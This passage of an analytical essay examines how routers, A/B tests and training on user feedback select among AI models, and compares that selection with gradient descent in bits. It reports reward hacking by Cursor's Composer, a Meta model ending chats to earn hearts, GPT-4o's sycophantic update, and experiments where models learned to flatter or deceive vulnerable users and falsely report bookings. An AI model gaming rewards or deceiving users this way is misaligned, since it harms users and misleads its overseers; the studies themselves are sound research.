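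Microsoft now makes this kind of choice continually. In Millward's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* (2026), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, describes AI models as "an input" to a company's own systems and presents Microsoft's products as a layer on top of them. By October 2026, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that sends each task to whichever model is expected to offer the best combination of quality, speed and cost. A vendor whose model does badly in that comparison can lose work to a rival even if no customer changes supplier.

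## Does choosing a model for each query make selection stronger?

Copilot's automatic mode is a *router*, software that decides which model answers each query. A subscriber to one AI product may compare it with its rivals once a year, but a router compares the available versions every time someone asks a question. That sounds like a great deal more selection. A typical router works like this:

1. It estimates each version's chance of answering the query well, based on how the versions did on other queries.
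2. It estimates what each answer would cost, which depends on the version's price and the length of the answer.
3. It combines the two estimates into a score and picks the version with the highest one.
4. It may record how the answer turned out and adjust its estimates.

According to Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, many routers use a scoring rule equivalent to this one:

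score = (value of a good answer × chance of a good answer) − cost

Suppose a good answer is worth 20 cents. A strong version costs 5 cents per answer and a cheap one costs half a cent.

| Query | Strong version's chance | Cheap version's chance | Strong version's score | Cheap version's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| Moderately hard | 70% | 20% | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| Very hard | 10% | 2% | −3.0 | −0.1 |

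The router uses the cheap version for the easy query because both versions would probably get it right, and for the very hard one because both would probably fail. It would also use the cheap version for the moderately hard query if the answer had to be three times as long, because the strong version would then cost 15 cents and score −1, against 2.5 for the cheap one. Queries with long answers tend to be harder, so this rule can send the queries that most need the strong version to the cheap one.

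### An early router

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built routers that chose between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model that cost about a hundredth as much. They used about 65,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to train programs to predict how likely the stronger model was to win on a given query. If the probability reached a chosen threshold, the router sent the query to GPT-4. Raising the threshold saved money because fewer queries went to GPT-4.

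Routers did best on a set of 160 open-ended questions, where the best one closed half the gap in quality between the two versions by sending 13.4% of the questions to GPT-4. Choosing questions at random required sending 49% to get the same result. The router did this well only after Ong and colleagues added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 to the training data. On school mathematics problems, routers trained on the votes alone did slightly worse than random choice, probably because few of the voters' queries resembled those problems.

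The routers also worked with new pairs of versions, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet, without retraining. They had apparently learned something about which queries need a strong version, regardless of which company makes it.

### GPT-5's router

A vendor can also route among its own versions. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a combination of a fast version, a slower one that reasons for longer, and a router. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* lists signals used to train the router, including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. Such a router moves work between one vendor's versions, so it does not directly change any vendor's market share. The vendor also decides how much weight the router gives to the vendor's own costs.

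The reaction was hostile enough for Fortune to run the headline *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of steering costly requests to cheaper versions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. OpenAI let users choose a mode by hand, and then gradually retreated from automatic routing:

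- In December 2025 it stopped switching free users and subscribers to its Go plan to the reasoning version automatically (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*).
- In March 2026 it moved the automatic mode into a configuration menu for paying users, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026).
- In June it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a list of effort levels, such as Instant, Medium and High. Automatic switching from Instant to Medium became an optional setting (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026)).
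- By late October, Plus and Pro subscribers no longer had an automatic setting on the web, though business customers did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

Cost may explain the change for free users better than any failure of the router. But paying users often know things that cannot be determined from the query, such as whether they need a careful answer or a quick one.

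### Routers that choose between vendors

OpenRouter, Microsoft and several smaller companies offer routers that choose among different vendors' models. Routers could change vendors' market shares, but so far they are not very good at choosing. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with GPT-5, the most accurate single model in its test. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or could match it at 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter's router was 24.7% less accurate.

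Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, on 800 tasks. They compared the routers with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that made the total cost the same. All the commercial routers were less accurate than the random choice, by 1 to 10.5 percentage points, although the smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues work for a company, Fastino Labs, but their results don't favor the router they built, which also did no better than the random choice.

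In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods with a perfect router, which picks a model that gets the query right whenever there is one. Even the best methods fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of it, depending on the set of queries. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past queries and uses whichever model did best on them, was about as accurate as any.

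The routers had mostly learned which versions are best on average. They still chose those versions when only a few others could answer a query, and such queries caused more than half of the shortfall. Using ten times as much training data and larger, better-adapted networks to read the queries raised accuracy by only 1.24 points. Little of the shortfall comes from versions answering correctly by luck. When Lu and colleagues asked each question ten times and took the majority result, 93% of the shortfall remained.

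Some routers barely vary their choice from query to query. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), trained routers sent practically every query to the smallest version. On medical exam questions, the version the router chose answered correctly 39% of the time, though for about 83% of the questions at least one available version answered correctly. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which routers with larger budgets increasingly pick the most expensive version even when a cheap one would do.

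### Why a million choices are not 3 million bits

Choosing one of eight versions is at most 3 bits of selection. If a router makes a million such choices, they don't add up to 3 million bits of selection pressure on the versions.

Suppose the eight versions start with equal shares of the queries, and a router then sends every query to the same version. Each choice picks one version out of eight, which is 3 bits. The relative entropy between the old shares and the new ones is also 3 bits, whether the router handles a thousand queries or a million, because every choice after the first repeats the same ranking.

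Now suppose that each version is best for an eighth of the queries, and a perfect router sends every query to the best version. Each choice again amounts to 3 bits, but every version keeps its original share, so the router has matched queries to versions without selecting among the versions.

Real routers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the bits divide exactly:

average bits per query = bits of matching + bits of change in shares

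The matching term is the mutual information between the query and the version that answers it. If a router sends half the queries to version A, a quarter each to B and C, and none to the other five, the change in shares is:

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.125) + 2 × 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.125) = 1.5 bits

If the router's choice depends only on the query, the other 1.5 bits measure how it matches models to queries. More queries of the same kind do not increase either number.

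The matching may not be useful, either. Wang and colleagues found that most commercial routers sent nearly all the queries from one source, such as a set of mathematics problems, to the same version. Within a source, the choice had little to do with how hard the query was.

Choosing a model for each query doesn't change any version's weights. A vendor could use a record of a million successes and failures to find exactly where its version is weak, but the record affects the weights only if the vendor trains on it.

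### When the buyer is a program

Some of the buyers are now AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and query a version at each one. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on OpenRouter and reported a rise in this kind of use. They also noted that users select the version that handles each request. If a developer sets up an agent to use one version, that one decision determines where its next ten thousand queries go, so agents can account for a lot of traffic without making many choices.

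An agent that chose a model for each query could be more selective than many people are. About a third of the people in the search engine experiment never reconsidered their default, but a program can check prices before every query. A programming agent can also run the code it receives to see whether it works. *Router-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained to consult other models, several times if necessary. It consulted them more often on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

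However, switching versions in the middle of a task takes extra computation, because the new version has to process the whole history, while the current one can reuse some of its earlier computation. An agent may therefore choose a version only once per task, even if it sends hundreds of queries.

### One version, many hosts

A router may also have to choose between companies that run the same version. Some vendors publish a version's weights, and anyone with enough chips can then host that version and sell access to it. These open-weight versions accounted for about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

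*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined the hosts using data from the last quarter of 2025. Most hosts charged within 5% of the official price for popular versions, but they differed much more in speed, in how much text they accepted at once, and in reliability. Some were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%. Some hosts reported success when they had returned nothing.

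Choosing a host for each request cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8% compared with the official price, and raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90%. The data come from AI Ping, a routing service that employs several of the researchers, who therefore had an interest in finding that routing helps. The result is still plausible, because a router can look up a host's price and recent speed, whereas it has to predict whether a model will answer correctly.

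If every host runs the same weights, selection among hosts can only favour those that run the model well, because there is no more honest or more capable version to choose. But the study could not confirm that the weights were the same. A host can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which may change the answers. A router that compared only price and speed would then favour the altered copy, even if its answers were slightly worse.

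### What routers reward

Routers can select only for qualities that someone has measured. At AI Ping, 77.1% of default routing settings put performance, such as speed, ahead of price. Routers trained on test results also select for correct answers, at least to the kinds of questions tested. Routers trained on votes, like the first ones Ong and colleagues built, select for whatever the voters liked, which could include flattery.

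According to the 2026 survey, a single score also cannot distinguish a choice that wasted money but did no harm from one that saved money but gave the wrong answer. When someone tries to trick an AI system into breaking its safety rules, a router that sorts queries by category can send the attempt to a weaker, less safe model. Routers also rarely see what happens after an answer, so a subtle mistake that costs the user money a year later will probably never affect the score.

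### Sharper selection, or room for specialists?

Routers could strengthen selection because they don't keep using a model out of habit and can act on very small differences. A version that is 0.05 standard deviations more capable than a rival gets about 15% more use at the same price, according to the formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter's sales. A router that always picks the highest-scoring model could send that version all of the rival's queries on the day it is released. But a lead that small may be due to chance in testing, in which case selection would be fast but nearly random.

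On the other hand, a buyer who has to use one version for everything will probably choose a good all-rounder. A router can leave the easy queries to a cheap version and send translations to one that is good at translating. When Ong and colleagues' best router sent 13.4% of queries to GPT-4, Mixtral answered the other 86.6%. Mixtral would not have earned much from them, though. At the prices in the study, and with answers of equal length, GPT-4's share of the spending would be:

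(0.134 × 24.7) / (0.134 × 24.7 + 0.866 × 0.24) ≈ 94%

A cheap version can therefore stay in wide use while bringing in little money to develop its successor.

The evidence on specialists is mixed. Li and colleagues found in *LLMRouterBench* that no single version led in every subject, which was especially clear among 20 small versions, some built for a particular field. Wang and colleagues studied 26 mostly newer versions and found that one number for each version's capability and one for each query's difficulty predicted the results almost as well as a statistical model that allowed for eight kinds of specialization. They also calculated that a router given each query's difficulty would need only two versions to come within one percentage point of the best possible mix.

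If that is right, a very good router would stop using most of the 26 versions, and today's routers keep many of them in use largely because they choose badly. However, the tests were in English and mostly had answers that a computer could check, so they would miss a version that was especially good at role-play or that people enjoyed talking to.

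## How do market signals become changes to a model's weights?

Unlike routing, training on users' reactions changes a model's weights, and several vendors now do it. The process usually goes like this:

1. Users react to answers. They press a thumbs-up button, accept a suggestion, send an annoyed follow-up or come back the next day.
2. The vendor turns each reaction into a number, the reward. If reactions are rare, it trains a second network, a *reward model*, to predict how users would react to answers that nobody has rated.
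3. Training adjusts the weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning.
4. The vendor gives the new weights to some randomly chosen users and compares their reactions with those of other users. This is an A/B test.
5. If the results look good, the vendor releases the new weights to everyone.

### When programmers press Tab

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is a lot of data to train on.

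Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training for reward teaches Tab to show nothing when it would probably be wrong. (Cursor's real formula also takes account of the size of the suggestion.) After each reaction, training changes every weight:

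change in weight = step size × reward × slope

The slope is how fast the logarithm of the suggestion's probability rises as that weight increases. Accepting a suggestion therefore makes similar ones more likely, and rejecting it makes them less likely, even if the programmer doesn't explain what was wrong.

The calculation is valid only for suggestions made by the current weights. Cursor therefore has to release each new set of weights to users before it can calculate the next step, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all of the reduction was in rejected suggestions.

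The signal is crude, however. In an open-source imitation of this system, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer has just stepped away from the keyboard.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can collect users' reactions, update the weights, and test and release the new version in about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

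Composer also learned to raise its reward without improving the product, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. It made edits less and less often until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

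Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will complain. This is plausible for programming, where bad code often fails soon after someone runs it, but less so for conversation, where people may enjoy the trick.

### Training on hearts

Most people who chat with an AI system never rate its answers. Meta lets users put a heart on an answer from its assistant, Meta AI, but only about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts for training. They first trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts.

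For ten earlier updates to the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore estimate how users would react to new weights before anyone had tried them.

Han and colleagues then trained three variants of a Llama network. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but they differed in how much weight the training gave to hearts:

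| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each variant answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test. The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may have sent many.

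The goodbyes were a reward hack. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The variant that weighted hearts most heavily sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both variants trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

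This outcome is odd because Meta had chosen hearts partly for their link with users returning. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But the 28% gain in hearts was only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, a gain that small would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

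The reward model had more serious faults. It gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, and it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Removing the misleading refusals from its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to keep the assistant from becoming too obliging. With the new tone, hearts increased most in emotional conversations: role-play, relationship support and companionship.

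### Choosing a winner before release

An A/B test is a form of selection within a single vendor. The variants differ, copying preserves their weights exactly, and the vendor expands the winner from a small share of users to all of them. Choosing the best of eight variants provides up to 3 bits of selection, compared with about a seventh of a bit in a year from customers moving between vendors, based on Menlo Ventures' figures.

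The winner may just have been lucky, though. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examines this problem on the voting site Chatbot Arena, which let a few vendors test variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4, enough for almost 5 bits of selection.

To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues entered the same network twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Picking the best variant gains more when the variants differ, as when two variants of a bigger network scored 1059 and 1097. The paper also simulates this gain but gives inconsistent results, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and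 about 50 for twenty in another.

Vendors can also train on the questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a vendor that competes on the site, but the experiment with identical copies would be hard to dismiss.

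### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. The April changes involved user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

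The company then had to choose among the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that people preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

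OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each new version said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

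The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

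OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The longer account adds that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the thumbs-up reward probably contributed, but we don't know how much.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, take its testers' impressions more seriously, sometimes let volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. These reforms are sensible because they stop OpenAI from releasing a variant only because users like it. However, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, OpenAI still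 used returning users as a key measure of success and later made ChatGPT warmer. The investigation documented 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to the chatbot, three of which ended in death.

### Why ratings tell a vendor more than lost customers do

A customer who cancels a subscription may have read thousands of answers. The vendor learns that the customer has left, but not which answer prompted the cancellation or whether the reason was price. A thumbs-down, by contrast, applies to one answer. An A/B test can show that new weights changed users' behaviour, because the vendor assigns users to the old or new weights at random.

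User ratings also change the weights without anyone having to interpret them. Training on user feedback turns each reaction directly into corrections to the weights, as often as every few hours. By contrast, when rivals were gaining on ChatGPT in December 2025, OpenAI's staff had to work out how to improve it. The chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told them to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he did not say exactly which fixes should come first.

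But even a large amount of information can come from unrepresentative users. Users who give hearts differ from the vast majority who don't, and users who dislike an answer may stop giving feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed ChatGPT flattering them stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. If they no longer rate its conversation, a larger share of the remaining ratings will come from people who enjoy flattery, and further training could make the model flatter users more.

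### Learning whom to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They started with a small Llama network that had already had safety training. Other AI systems played the users and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings over several rounds. They used four settings:

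- **Therapy.** Users wanted approval for something harmful, such as drug use or theft. The network learned to encourage them.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see this. The network learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The network learned to leave out the drawbacks.
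- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The network learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme. Larger networks, including one from Google with 27 billion weights, behaved similarly.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The network learned to recognize these users from hints about their character, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave the other 98% suitable advice, which earned more reward than treating everyone the same way.

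Such behaviour is hard to detect. If 2% of users are of this kind, a vendor that checks 100 random conversations should expect only two with them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed no difference between the network trained with this share of such users and the original.

The obvious defences worked only partly. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, the network did better on safety tests but remained nearly as harmful in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also used another AI system to remove conversations it judged harmful before training updated the weights. This often helped, but in the booking setting the network stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried, more subtly, to discourage people from travelling.

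These experiments cannot show how common such behaviour is in real products, because the users were simulated and the situations were designed so that bad behaviour would be rewarded. But they do give a reason to prefer paid raters to users. A network usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training cannot teach it to exploit that person's particular weaknesses, whereas users often reveal theirs in the conversation.

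### Competing for customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou used simulated competition to train two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. Another also taught it to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

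El and Zou then compared each trained network with its original. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained network won, so 50% would mean no gain. These are the results of the training that included people's reasons:

| Task | Network | Win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after | Change for each point of win rate gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +0.7 points |
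| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +0.05 points |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +0.5 points |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +0.3 points |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +0.4 points |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −0.9 points |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, but the amount that accompanied each improvement in performance varied widely. Llama became much better at selling with hardly any more deception, and it became more truthful on social media. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 14% rise increased the win rate by 5.9 points.

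A large relative increase can also represent very few messages. Deception in Qwen's sales pitches rose by about 40%, from roughly nine deceptive pitches out of 1,024 to roughly 13. One typical deceptive pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, deception in sales still rose, by 18%, but election disinformation did not change.

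El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained network's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This nearly matches the simulation, so the network had learned something about real buyers' tastes. But the buyers saw only the descriptions and never received a product, so they couldn't punish a false claim by returning the product.

### Further tests in 2026

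The closest thing to a replication is *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for the best deal it could get as a buyer or seller. The model became less honest, even though the training did not reward deception and included a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

More lying does not always bring more success. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against each other for work, and most deceived their counterparts without being told to. When told that deception was allowed, the agents lied more but did not win more single-round contests. In multi-round contests, one group of strong agents won 80% of the time without this permission and 66% with it. Competition may therefore favour moderate deception over the maximum.

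*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences increases flattery whenever flattering answers are overrepresented among the answers with the highest rewards. Suppose a network flatters the user in 30% of all its answers but in 50% of its highest-reward answers. Training moves it towards the highest-reward answers, so flattery becomes more common.

Some evidence suggests that the condition holds. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an analysis of preference data published by Anthropic found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But user feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. One study found it in networks that had only been pretrained, although another could not reproduce this with OpenAI's networks.

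### What limits the influence of user feedback

Vendors can limit flattery by changing the training objective. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes keeping the model as close as possible to the result of ordinary preference training without letting it flatter more than it did before that training. To do this, vendors need a reliable way to measure flattery, which OpenAI's release process lacked in April 2025.

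Telling an AI system not to flatter is less reliable. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that this instruction made a Llama network agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree than without it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a network that resists its users' opinions may also ignore their good evidence.

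Another approach is to change what success depends on. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes that the operator of an online marketplace lower the reputations of AI agents that trade there dishonestly. The operator can do this without access to the agents' weights, but a person chatting alone with an assistant has no operator to rely on.

User feedback is only one part of training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as it used for Composer 2. In one kind of task, Composer removes a feature from a program and then has to rebuild it. The program's own tests determine the reward, so users' opinions don't affect it. Cursor also runs its standard tests on weights trained on user reactions before releasing them. Most vendors release new weights far less often than Cursor does, and many rely on fixed datasets or paid raters, so their users' reactions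 take longer to have an effect.

Some vendors restrict what their customers can train for. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media attention.

Vendors choose most of these limits, and competition can change their choices. Han and colleagues thought that a weight of 0.1 on hearts gave a good balance between pleasing users and helping them. A vendor losing users to a rival whose model pleased them more might prefer 0.3.

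## How does the market's selection compare with gradient descent?

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, whereas customers switching vendors change how widely each set of weights is used. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two in bits, so the estimate below is new and rough, built from figures that different people collected for other purposes.

### A rough estimate

Judging by shares of business spending on APIs, selection among vendors came to about 0.14 bits between 2025 and 2026. This could easily be wrong by half or more. Menlo Ventures (2025) based its mid-2025 shares on usage in working products, whereas this estimate uses spending, and a16z's survey would give a different starting point. A few large customers also account for most of the money. If each year's result effectively depended on 40 big spenders, we would expect an apparent change of about 0.1 bits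 even if the market had not really changed. But the true figure cannot be very large, because even if Anthropic had gone from its 40% share to the whole market, selection would have been log₂(1/0.40), or 1.3 bits.

The same formula does not work for versions, because a new version starts the year with a share of zero and the formula divides by that share. We can instead count the versions a buyer could choose from. About 11 frontier versions a year appeared on OpenRouter, so picking one is at most log₂ 11, or 3.5 bits. Counting all 358 versions in the OpenRouter data as candidates would raise this only to 8.5 bits.

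In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task supplies at most one bit if the reward records only success or failure. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of ways to adjust large networks that use less computation, applies this to two training runs. The company's own run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, for at most about 320,000 bits. The run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for at most about 5.3 million bits.

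These figures are ceilings, because an attempt supplies a full bit only if the network had an even chance of success. If the chance is p:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 90% success rate this is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08, because an almost certain success provides very little information. But a reward that gives partial credit can supply more than one bit.

Pretraining supplies far more information because it gives the network the right answer after every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. That falls to about 11 bits once the network has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the context well. Ord puts GPT-4's training data at roughly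 10 trillion tokens, which at 3 bits each gives 30 trillion bits. He estimates that the network's weights could store about the same amount.

However, much of that information is useless. The digits of a random telephone number on a web page add bits but don't help a model predict the next page. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a way to separate this randomness from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The useful information in pretraining could therefore be far less than 30 trillion bits.

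| Process | Bits |
|---|---|
| Customers moving between vendors for a year | about 0.14 |
| A buyer choosing one of a year's frontier versions | at most 3.5 |
| Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics run | at most 320,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | at most 5.3 million |
| Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens | about 30 trillion |

On these figures, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning supplied up to 1.5 million times as many bits as choosing a version, and pretraining supplied nearly 9 trillion times as many. No plausible correction to the survey data would close such a gap.

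### Do the bits measure the same thing?

The table's market figures measure how narrow a choice was or how far the shares moved, while its training figures measure how much information came in, so the two are not directly comparable. By the training measure, a million customers choosing among four vendors also supply up to 2 million bits, but most of those bits are redundant, as they are when a router sends every query to the same version.

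It is fairer to ask how narrow the result of training is. Suppose we tried to produce a language model by selection alone, setting all the weights at random, checking the network's behaviour and starting again if it was wrong. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, worked out the odds for Pythia 31M, a very small language model. The chance that random weights would behave almost exactly like the trained ones was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is like guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. In bits:

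360,000,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.2 billion

Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close their estimate is, but their method tends to underestimate the chance and so overestimate the number of bits. A file of 31 million 32-bit weights holds only about 1 billion bits, which also suggests that 1.2 billion overstates what the network learned. Even a hundredth of that estimate would be millions of times a buyer's 3.5 bits, and Pythia 31M is tiny by today's standards.

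Some bits are also more useful than others. Ord points out that pretraining teaches a network the exact wording of hasty comments on discussion boards, while learning whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always useful. Reinforcement learning on long tasks may supply one bit for every 10,000 to 1 million tokens the network writes, as little as a millionth of what pretraining supplies per token. Yet it has greatly improved networks' abilities in mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess is that it teaches narrow skills very well and broad ones badly, as with an earlier system that could beat any human at Go but could not play noughts and crosses.

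A customer's decision to renew a subscription is about as sparse a signal as the reward for a long programming task. If the customer has received 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, the decision provides at most one bit of information about half a million tokens. Unlike the reward, it changes the model's weights only if the vendor trains on it.

### How much a few bits can change

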